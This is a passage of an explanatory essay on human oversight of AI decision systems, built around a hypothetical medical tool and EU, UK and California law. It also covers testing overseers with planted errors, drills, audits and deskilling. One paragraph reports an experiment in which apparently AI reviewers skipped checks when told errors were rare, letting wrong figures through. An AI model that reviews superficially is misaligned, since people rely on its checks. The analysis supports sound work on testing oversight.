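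But if the hospital says exactly who is affected, and all kidney patients switch to doctors who are right 80 per cent of the time, accuracy rises to 87.2 per cent. The loss of trust is useful here because it occurs among the patients DocBot serves badly. In practice, some other patients would probably switch too, and the hospital would have to win them back by showing that it had fixed the fault.

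The demand for someone to blame can also defeat accountability. Suppose DocBot's supplier has a contract saying that doctors make every final decision. After a fatal dose, the supplier cites the contract, and the hospital suspends the doctor who signed the plan. The doctor has become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the software's error. The public sees that somebody has answered for the death, but the error remains in the software, which other hospitals keep using. Green also objects to oversight policies because he thinks they let suppliers and public agencies avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do.

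### When the goals support one another

The four goals fit together best when an overseer has information that the system lacks. A doctor who asks a patient about her drugs and learns that she is allergic to one of them can correct the system's plan and prevent an injury. The patient also has good reason to trust the hospital, because the doctor listened to her. If the doctor records the reason for the change, auditors and developers can learn from it.

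The conflict between accuracy and uptake disappears if the review makes DocBot more accurate. In the first example, a review that raised accuracy from 90 to 91 per cent would give 88.8 per cent accuracy across all patients, which is better than when doctors sign without reading. A hospital with an effective review therefore has nothing to gain from a fake one. But an effective review is hard to provide when the system is already very accurate, because few doctors can improve on it.

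Even when the goals do not conflict in principle, the doctor has limited time to meet them all. If a hospital expects her to review every plan and talk to every patient, her reviews will probably be superficial and her conversations hurried.

### Three views on when to require a human

Researchers who agree that human oversight often fails disagree about how to respond. Walter wants high-risk uses of AI to rely on human oversight only where tests show that it prevents harm. The simplest version of his test compares outcomes with and without human oversight. He thinks the AI Act should limit or prohibit human involvement where it fails to prevent harm, makes harm worse or adds new biases.

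This would expose the doctor who signs plans without reading them, because her patients' results would be the same without her. It would also stop regulators from assuming that oversight works because it sounds sensible. But a test can give the wrong answer if it measures too little. If BetterTogether measured only the accuracy of DocBot's plans, it would find that they were 87 per cent accurate with the doctor and 90 per cent accurate without her, and it would remove her. In the first example, 30 in 100 patients would then refuse DocBot, and accuracy for all patients would fall. The test therefore has to include people who refuse the system, and it would also need some way to value a hearing.

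Such a test would need about 1,770 plans in each group to distinguish 87 from 90 per cent reliably, by the formula used earlier for referral rates. A large hospital could manage that, but a small agency that makes a few hundred decisions a year would find it harder.

Green asks whether an institution should use the algorithm at all. In the 2021 version of his paper, he examined 40 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do the oversight these policies require. He would make government agencies justify using an algorithm and show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

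Green would allow human oversight that is supported by evidence, so Walter overstates the disagreement by citing Green as someone who would abandon it altogether. The bigger difference is that Green does not think good oversight is enough to justify a system. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes an article he co-wrote, which warns against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to harms from AI.

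The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a strong case for Green's approach. Under it, the tax authorities would have had to justify scoring parents on their citizenship and show that officials could catch a score's mistakes without knowing the reasons for it. It is hard to see how they could have shown that. Testing only the officials might have led the authorities to inform them better without anyone asking whether the model should exist.

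But democratic approval might not protect the people a system affects. Most voters do not claim welfare, and they may approve a system that claimants have good reason to fear. Green's approach can also delay useful systems. Suppose a hospital gives 10,000 patients a year plans that are right 80 per cent of the time, and DocBot would raise this to 85 per cent. Waiting a year for approval would then mean 500 more wrong plans. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* similarly argues that failing to use better decision tools in hospitals and schools already does harm. Green's proposal is for governments, so a private hospital or employer would need some other body to examine its case.

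Markus Langer and his colleagues, writing in In-Mind, want organisations to first specify what the human is for. Someone assigned to catch errors needs different training and working conditions from someone who helps people contest decisions. They criticise the AI Act for focusing on risk, where the evidence for human oversight is limited, and neglecting other things a person can contribute. They also see oversight as one layer of risk management and warn against expecting overseers to handle every risk the other layers leave.

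This explains why BetterTogether might keep a doctor who adds no accuracy, and how the hospital should judge her. If her purpose is to hear patients, the hospital should find out whether they can reach her and whether what they say ever changes a plan. But an organisation can name a purpose after the fact to excuse a failure. A hospital whose doctors catch no errors might claim they were always there for "the human touch". Langer and his colleagues reject oversight that only reassures people, but enforcing this requires someone to hold the hospital to the purpose it named at the start.

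The three proposals are mostly compatible, because each deals with a different decision. A hospital could justify using DocBot, as Green asks, then state what its doctors should achieve as overseers and test whether they do. It might conclude that doctors should hold plans with potentially fatal doses and meet patients whom DocBot refuses treatment, but leave the other plans alone unless a patient asks for a review.

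It is harder to decide what to do when the human fails the test. In his policy brief, Walter proposes limiting or removing the human, but he says in The Parliament Magazine that nobody should use a system in its current form if oversight cannot prevent its biases. Each answer suits a different case. If DocBot alone is safer and fairer than the doctors it would replace, the hospital can remove a doctor whose only job was to correct it. If a system is acceptable only because someone is supposed to catch its mistakes, as with the Dutch benefits model, and nobody can, the organisation should stop using it.

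## What the law requires of overseers

The law may require a hospital to keep doctors overseeing DocBot even if they make its plans worse. The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed rules. Providers, which develop or market AI systems, must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Deployers, which use the systems, must appoint the overseers, who have neither of these duties themselves.

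Neither duty applies yet. The EU postponed both in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as hiring, policing and the courts. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems in Annex I, where AI is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates. DocBot would probably fall under Annex I as medical software, so a European hospital would have nearly two years to prepare.

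### The stated aim of oversight

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged. Under its second paragraph, oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This aim covers safety and, through fundamental rights, much of what Laux calls human values.

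Accuracy is not part of Article 14's aim. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but that duty concerns the system's design. A doctor who prevents a few deaths while adding many harmless errors would therefore serve Article 14's aim much better than one who corrects only harmless errors.

Article 14 does not mention trust either. Trust appears only among the Act's general aims, which include promoting "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI" (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). So a hospital cannot comply with Article 14 by showing that its patients feel reassured.

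Article 14 emphasizes risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, so it should not rely on doctors to catch a known fault in DocBot that it could have fixed.

### What the overseer must be able to do

The provider must supply the system so that overseers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". A separate paragraph adds a check by two people for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example from their faces). Article 14 does not assign a goal to each clause, so the goals in this table are interpretations.

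| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Main goal | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Safety | How much understanding is enough |
| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Accuracy | Whether awareness has to change her decisions |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Accuracy | Whether she must be able to explain it to the person affected |
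| 14(4)(d) | Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Human values, accuracy and safety | When she should do so |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Safety | How quickly the stop has to work |
| 14(5) | Confirm an identification separately from a second person before anyone acts on it | Human values | How independent the two checks must be |

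Article 13 supports the clause on understanding limits by requiring the provider's instructions to include the system's tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. A doctor who reads that DocBot is 99 per cent accurate knows that she needs strong evidence to override it. But the instructions need to describe performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", so she may never learn that DocBot works less well for some of her patients.

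The clause on automation bias is weaker than it looks. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice lowered doctors' scores even though they had been trained to question it. The clause also omits the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which a provider could make worse by putting a warning on every screen in order to comply.

The override clause lets overseers override the system but doesn't say when they should. The stated aim of Article 14 suggests using the low threshold required for safety rather than the 50 per cent threshold required for accuracy, but the hospital still has to tell its doctors which one to use.

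### The exception that Parliament wanted

In its 2023 negotiating position on the Act, the European Parliament proposed that overseers should not interfere if this would increase risks or harm performance. Parliament adopted that position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The current clause on stopping the system contains no similar exception.

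Half of the idea was sensible, because stopping a surgical robot in the middle of a cut could be worse than letting it finish. The half about performance would have been harmful by ruling out most precautionary stops.

The final text addresses the danger of stopping a system mainly through design. The provider must supply a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state", and the overseer doesn't have to work out in an emergency whether she may press it. A provider could still argue that a stop button would not be "appropriate and proportionate" for a system that has no safe state.

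### Two people for each identification

Under the rule for remote biometric identification, protecting rights can reduce accuracy. Suppose a facial recognition system produces 1,000 matches, of which 100 are wrong, and each reviewer confirms 30 per cent of the wrong matches and 95 per cent of the right ones. One reviewer would confirm 30 wrong matches and 855 right ones. If two reviewers judge independently and must both agree, they would confirm nine wrong matches and about 812 right ones.

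The second reviewer prevents 21 false identifications but loses about 43 correct ones, so the total number of errors rises. This is worthwhile if a wrongful arrest is more than about twice as bad as a missed match. The benefit disappears if the second reviewer sees her colleague's answer and just agrees with it. The Act requires the two to verify each match "separately", and the system's logs must identify them, but it does not specify whether one may see the other's verdict.

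The rule also has a large exception. National or EU law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, though a false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty. Police who identify someone from recorded footage still may not make a decision that harms the person legally based on the system's output alone.

### The people a deployer must appoint

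Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The first three correspond to two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. Competence and training help an overseer understand what she sees (epistemic access), and authority lets her change it (causal power).

The article does not clearly cover the other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions. A hospital could appoint a well-trained doctor with full authority, give her 80 plans an hour to review and reward her for speed. A regulator might object that she lacked "necessary support", but the Act does not define "support", so it is unclear whether the word includes time.

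The division of work between provider and deployer widens this gap. The provider chooses the oversight measures before it sells the system, when it may not know how many plans each doctor will review. The deployer knows the workload, but remains free to organise its staff when it carries out those measures.

Deployers must also monitor how the system works. If a hospital has reason to think that DocBot poses a risk even when doctors follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the system and tell both the regulator and the provider or distributor. The hospital must keep the system's logs for at least six months. Six months of logs is too little to detect unfairness in one doctor's cases. A doctor who reviews 40 plans a month would have 240 cases, and detecting the ten-point gap in referrals described earlier takes about 770. The combined logs of four such doctors would be enough if they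 record each patient's sex.

The Act originally required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Under the amendments, they only have to take measures to help their staff develop that knowledge. The European Parliament and Council justify the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. Article 26 still requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary training.

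These articles give the person affected less than they give the overseer. Deployers of Annex III systems must tell people that they are subject to the system, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of many decisions based on such systems. Public bodies that use these systems must also describe their oversight and complaint arrangements in an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. All these duties apply only to Annex III systems, so if DocBot fell only under Annex I, the Act would not require the hospital to tell a patient that DocBot wrote her plan, or to explain it to her.

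### A human does not make a system low-risk

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, an employer cannot avoid these duties by having a manager make the final choice. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that human involvement does not change what a system is for, so it does not affect whether the system is high-risk. A tool that ranks job applicants remains high-risk even if a manager reads every application. Nor can a company avoid the duties by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts, because the guidelines treat linked systems, including AI agents that work together, as a whole.

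A company can become a provider without developing anything. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that sets up an AI agent to sift CVs. The organisation must then meet Article 14's design requirements, although it may know little about how the underlying model works.

The guidelines are not binding, but regulators will probably use them as a benchmark, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). Consultation on the draft closed on 23 June 2026, and the Commission is expected to finish the guidelines before the high-risk rules apply.

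Technical standards should eventually make "effectively overseen" more precise. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU publishes them in its Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. The rest were still in development, so providers have no harmonised standard devoted to human oversight.

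### When a human takes a decision outside the rule

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

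These rights serve dignity and accountability, but they also give organisations a reason to add a person who does nothing. A lender that automatically rejects 2,000 applicants must give each of them a chance to reach a human. If an employee takes every final decision, Article 22 no longer requires this.

Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018 are meant to prevent this. Under them, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. This excludes the doctor who signs plans unread, but the guidelines do not set a minimum time for a review or provide a way to prove that one took place.

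The EU Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's automated score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no effective protection, because the bank made the decision but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

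In February 2025 the court added that people can demand an explanation they can understand of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result. A lender therefore cannot meet that demand with a complex formula. This right to an explanation comes close to what a fair hearing requires.

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery, but left Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged. In November 2025, however, the Commission separately proposed changing the GDPR to let a company automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could make it instead.

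### The United Kingdom

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

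This makes automation easier and relies more on second-degree oversight, since a rejected applicant can ask for a human after the decision.

The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. This puts into law the idea behind the European guidelines, but without their detail. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was the product of profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but a minister can make regulations specifying what does or does not count, which could make the test clearer or weaker.

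### California

The California Privacy Protection Agency has a more exact definition. Its regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. From January 2027, businesses that use it for such decisions must notify people and, with exceptions, let them opt out.

A person's involvement takes a tool outside these rules only if she knows how to interpret its output, reviews and analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The definition is demanding because it covers what the reviewer does as well as what she can do. A manager with full authority who never looks beyond the score would not meet it. But the definition sets no minimum for the analysis, so a business could still tell its staff to open every file without giving them time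 to read it.

The state's newest law, SB 947, covers only discipline and termination. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. He had vetoed a first version in October 2025, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He also argued that the privacy regulations already covered part of the problem. The vetoed bill would have applied to nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

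Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the decision. If that person concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. This gives the reviewer something close to a veto, which is more than the AI Act's override clause provides. But unlike the AI Act's Article 26, the law does not require the reviewer to have any training.

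The corroboration may be weak, because the reviewer can use the same data that produced the system's output instead of other evidence, such as a manager's evaluation or an interview with a witness. Suppose a system flags a warehouse worker because his scanner was idle for six hours. A reviewer who checks the scanner log will find six idle hours and corroborate the result. If she asks his manager, she may learn that he was on a safety course.

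SB 947 mainly serves accountability and accuracy in individual cases. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output, and must name someone to contact. The employee can ask for a description of the data about him that the system used. He has no right to a hearing before he loses his job, and the contact person need not have the power to reinstate him.

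Employers face a civil penalty of $500 for each violation. If a proper review costs $120 in staff time, the expected penalty for skipping it exceeds that cost only if the chance of having to pay is above 24 per cent. Courts can also impose other remedies. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it complied with the law or did not rely primarily on the system.

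California has also brought in AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The rule would apply to DocBot. AutoMedica, which has no doctors in the process, would probably break it. BetterTogether's compliance would depend on whether its doctors exercised any judgment when they signed.

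### How much reliance is too much

Outside the AI Act, the duties often depend on how heavily someone relied on a machine. The Court of Justice asks whether a bank "draws strongly" on a score, and SB 947 applies its main duties to employers that "primarily" rely on a system. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that the law does not define "primarily" and predicts court disputes over the term.

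Counting how often reviewers agree with the system will not settle such disputes, because careful and careless reviewers can agree with a good system equally often.

A better question is whether staff would have overruled the score if it had been wrong. A lender could test this by planting a few false scores among the real ones and checking whether its staff noticed. None of these laws expressly requires a deployer to run such a test, so an organisation can meet a requirement for meaningful human involvement on paper without knowing whether its overseers would catch a mistake.

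## Dividing the work among overseers and testing it

Before a hospital can test whether its overseers would catch mistakes, it has to decide who should catch which ones. One doctor can rarely catch them all. To make DocBot's plans more accurate, she should override a plan only if she thinks it is probably wrong, but to prevent deaths she may have to stop one that is almost certainly fine. To find unfair patterns she would need hundreds of patients' records, and to give patients a proper hearing she might need half an hour with each. She also cannot give the public independent evidence about her own work.

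### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. Real-time overseers monitor individual outputs and can change or halt them before they do harm. In the head-scan example, these are the radiologists who read the scans.

Systemic overseers look for problems across many cases. In the radiology department, they are senior radiologists, safety staff and the system's designers, who meet every week or month and after an incident or a software update. They look for signs such as a cluster of overrides, a change in how often the tool raises an alert, or a rise in requests for technical help. They can have the tool retrained, change how staff use it or suspend it.

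Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. They include regulators and the hospital's own compliance officers, and they can demand retraining, restrict the tool's use or withdraw its certification.

Overseers at different layers have to share what they find. A radiologist who corrects the same error five times in a week protects five patients, but the tool will keep making that error for her colleagues unless she reports it to someone who can fix it.

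In the radiology example, compliance overseers learn about patients' negligence claims, but nobody has the job of listening to patients. A hospital that wants oversight to protect patients' dignity has to add that role.

### Who does what at the hospital

BetterTogether could divide the work as follows.

| Goal | Overseer | Powers | Information | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Doctor who reviews selected plans | Change a plan or order a test | Patient's record, DocBot's error rate on similar cases, results of her past overrides | She corrects more plans than she spoils |
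| Safety | Safety officer | Suspend DocBot for one drug, one ward or the whole hospital without asking a manager | Live alerts, doctors' reports, incident records | Dangerous plans stopped in time, at a tolerable cost in needless stops |
| Human values: fairness | Auditor | Inspect all records and require changes to DocBot or the hospital's rules | Final decisions and outcomes for each group | Real gaps found with few false alarms, and smaller gaps at the next audit |
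| Human values: dignity and accountability | Doctor who hears patients | Reopen and change a decision | DocBot's actual reasons and the patient's account | Patients reach her in time, and good objections change decisions |
| Trust | Outside body | Inspect without notice and publish the results | Test results, complaints and the underlying records | Public trust matches measured performance |

The first doctor reviews only selected plans because checking everything can be ineffective and dispiriting. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline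 cases. The time limit made a full check almost impossible, but overseers in real jobs often have too little time as well.

The participants also wanted to know exactly what their role was, understand how the AI reached its marks, contribute something meaningful and talk to other overseers. Meeting these wishes matters for performance as well as comfort, because a bored doctor who thinks her work is pointless is unlikely to stay attentive.

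A small hospital may have to combine some of the roles. The doctor who hears from patients could also review plans, since patients may tell her things that DocBot does not know. But no one should audit their own decisions, and the outside body has to stay independent of the hospital.

Dividing the work also makes it easier for everyone to assume that someone else is dealing with a problem. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they listed the duties in a hypothetical hiring process, between two people who both had formal oversight roles. The hospital can reduce this risk by naming one person who must act on each kind of failure. For example, if a doctor finds a fatal dose, she holds that plan and calls the safety officer, who decides whether DocBot may go on prescribing the drug.

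### Testing reviewers with planted errors

To estimate a doctor's correction rate, the hospital can plant 100 wrong plans among those she reviews over several months, with a lock that stops the pharmacy from acting on them. If she corrects 30, her estimated correction rate is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 9 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.09

Halving this margin would take 400 planted errors.

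The hospital also needs her wrongful-override rate, which it can estimate by having independent doctors identify plans that were right before she saw them. If she spoils 20 out of 1,000, the rate is 2 per cent, give or take 0.9 points. She is 15 times as likely to correct a wrong plan as to spoil a right one, but the true ratio could plausibly be from about 9 to 25. If DocBot is 90 per cent accurate, the ratio has to exceed 9 for her to improve on it, so even 1,100 test cases are barely enough to show whether she helps. A hospital would usually have to pool the results of several doctors.

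Her rate of overriding DocBot cannot replace this test, because doctors with the same rate can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose 90 per cent of DocBot's plans are right, and two doctors each change 48 plans in 1,000. One corrects 30 wrong plans and spoils 18 right ones, which raises accuracy to 91.2 per cent. The other corrects five and spoils 43, which lowers it to 86.2 per cent. A very low override rate is no more informative, as explained earlier.

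*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, cites research by Kumar and colleagues showing that planted errors can make reviewers look better at catching mistakes than they are. One likely reason is that invented errors are easier to spot than real ones. The hospital should therefore reuse mistakes DocBot has made, and plant them rarely enough that doctors do not start expecting them.

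Reviewers may check less when they expect few errors. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers that appear to have been AI models checked drafts from a source with a 30 per cent error rate. When they were told the rate was 3 per cent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When they knew the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and none of the briefs contained a wrong figure. They corrected the figure whenever they looked at a line that showed it was wrong. If doctors behave similarly, the hospital should tell them DocBot's real error rate, and its tests should record which files the doctors open as well as which plans they change.

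Testing can also show that some plans do not need a review. The paper suggests requiring about 3/q audits in a row without an error, where q is the highest error rate the hospital would accept. If q is 1 per cent, that means 300 clean audits. A system with a true error rate of 1 per cent would pass all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so passing is good evidence that the rate is lower. But if the hospital would accept a fatal error in only one plan in 10,000, it would need 30,000 clean audits. Few hospitals could manage that, so most should probably keep another safeguard against fatal doses.

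### Drills, audits, appeals and surveys

The hospital can test the safety officer with surprise drills like those described earlier, timing each from the start of the failure until DocBot's last dangerous order is on hold. The slowest drills matter most. If a dose reaches the patient after 30 minutes, an average response of 12 minutes is not good enough when one drill in ten takes 40. Twenty successful drills in a row do not prove much, since an officer who fails one time in seven would manage that about 5 per cent of the time. Some drills should be false alarms, to show how quickly she can bring DocBot back when nothing is wrong.

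Testers can give an auditor sets of copied old records, some altered so that DocBot appears to refer ten per cent fewer women than men, and ask her which sets contain a gap. Each set needs enough patients to give her a fair chance of finding the gap, about 770 in the earlier example. The unaltered sets show how often she reports a gap that isn't there. This tests her ability to find unfairness, and the next audit of live decisions shows whether anyone acted on what she found.

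Appeal results are harder to interpret. If 40 per cent of patients who appeal win, DocBot may be making bad decisions, or the doctor who hears appeals may give in too easily. If only 1 per cent win, the original decisions may be sound, or the hearings may be a sham. An independent panel could rehear a sample of cases without knowing the first result. The sample should include patients who never appealed, because those with the strongest cases may not know they can appeal. The hospital should also record how long patients wait and whether anyone told them the real reason for the decision.

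A hospital can use surveys to learn whether patients' trust is warranted, but only if it compares the answers with its actual results. It could ask patients how many reviewed plans in 100 they think are right. If patients at two hospitals both say 90, but the true figures are 95 and 85, their trust is correct on average, but they can't tell which hospital is better. Repeating the survey after performance changes would show whether trust changes with it.

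### Checklists and experiments

All this testing is expensive, so regulators may prefer a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches. An inspector with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has been trained, has been warned about automation bias and has a stop button. This is quick, and it can reveal an obvious failure such as a missing button. But the doctors in the Pakistani trial would have met the training requirement, and flawed advice still misled them.

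Experiments show what overseers actually do, but designing them takes expertise, and the results may not apply to another hospital or the next version of DocBot. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiments, and small organisations may not be able to afford any. Some requirements, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer to test against.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But oversight can clearly pass a checklist and still not work, so it would be safer to choose the method based on what is at stake. A checklist might be enough for a tool that schedules routine appointments, but a hospital should test the people who are supposed to stop fatal doses even if their oversight passes the checklist.

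Whichever method they use, organisations should write down what counts as failure before they begin. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can later justify almost any arrangement as the best possible.

### When the workload grows

A good test result may not last, because AI can add work to review much faster than an organisation adds reviewers. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of changes as written by AI.

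The number of changes roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Software reviewed about 84 per cent, up from 19. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

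This did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature for the same collection of code. Perhaps many of the earlier reviews had been unnecessary, or the automated reviews made up for their loss. These measures miss some faults, though, including code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which did not assign AI tools at random.

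The company's target counted finished changes and did not measure how carefully anyone had reviewed them. A hospital could make the same mistake if it judges DocBot by the number of patients it treats. The hospital should limit the number of plans per doctor, based on tests of how many each can review well. If DocBot produces more than the doctors can review within that limit, the hospital can hire another doctor, select fewer plans for review or slow DocBot down. Otherwise doctors will decide for themselves what to skip, probably without telling anyone.

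### Whether overseers lose their skill

Doctors may also become worse at spotting errors if AI does most of the work. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The endoscopists used a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced an AI tool, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without the tool in the three months afterwards. Chance would not easily explain the difference, but the patients may have changed between the two periods.

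Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such decline. In their Norwegian trial, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent after stopping. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, but the improvement on their original rate disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors.

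The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. Its margin of error allows for a fall among experienced doctors from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies also measured slightly different things, so both results could be right.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, treats the loss of skill as an established problem, though the endoscopy studies do not support that much confidence. It sensibly recommends that people who work with AI regularly practise without it, as pilots do without autopilot. Practising on current patients could harm them if DocBot's plans are better than the doctor's. Hospitals can avoid this by using old cases with known outcomes, which would also give doctors feedback and show whether their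 skill is declining.

### Six ways to build distrust into oversight

Overseers can fail because they lack skill or because they have the wrong incentives. Laux proposes six principles for designing institutions to allow for both problems. He takes them from democratic theory, in particular Piotr Sztompka's idea that people can trust a democracy because it does not rely on its officials being trustworthy. He intends them mainly for public bodies, but most would suit a hospital too.

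The principle of justification requires an organisation to give evidence that its overseers can do their job. The tests above would provide some of this evidence, though it would be more convincing for safety than for fairness.

Periodical mandates limit how long an auditor can serve, so that she does not become too close to the company she inspects or too dependent on its fees. But if a new auditor needs a year to understand DocBot and the hospital's records, she spends half of a two-year term learning, compared with a fifth of a five-year term. Laux recommends some rotation along with a minimum standard of competence. The hospital could also stagger the terms, so that an experienced auditor can train each new one.

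Having several people decide together makes it harder for one corrupt or prejudiced person to control the result, and it can improve accuracy. If three auditors are each right 80 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 90 per cent of the time. Two auditors cannot outvote a mistake, so if the aim is better judgment, Laux would add a third person to the AI Act's check on biometric identification. The benefit shrinks if the auditors share blind spots, and groups can make their members' errors worse when everyone follows the first person to speak.

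Limiting the powers of each institution stops any one overseer from controlling everything. But the most powerful body may also have the most expertise, so reducing its power could lead to worse decisions. Laux would like several oversight bodies of similar technical ability to check one another, and thinks competition between them could help. Competition could also do harm if companies choose their own auditors, because the most lenient auditor may win the most business.

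Justiciability and accountability mean that people can appeal, complain to a regulator or go to court when oversight fails. Laux also considers making overseers legally liable for intentional or negligent failures. But liability might encourage a doctor to do whatever is easiest to defend in court, such as agreeing with DocBot.

Transparency requires organisations to publish, in terms ordinary people can understand, how their oversight works, how well overseers perform in tests and whether the overseers themselves rely on AI. Some details have to stay secret for a while, because a doctor who knows which errors the hospital will plant next month can prepare for them.

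Laux expects all six principles to improve incentives, but he is less sure that they will make overseers more competent, and he thinks rotation may make them less so. The principles rest on political theory rather than trials. A hospital that adopted all of them would still have to test whether its doctors can recognise a bad plan.

### Who audits from outside

The independence of outside auditors depends on the terms on which they work. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to show that the systems meet its requirements before selling them. Depending on the system, providers do this through internal checks or an outside assessor, known as a notified body. The duty is binding, but a provider that can choose its assessor is also the assessor's customer. Laux warns that auditors in this position may go easy on a powerful company to get hired again.

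Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, is voluntary. A voluntary body can start work without waiting for a law, and it may go further than the law requires. But a company that sets up such a body can usually also narrow its remit or stop paying for it, perhaps just when its findings become embarrassing.

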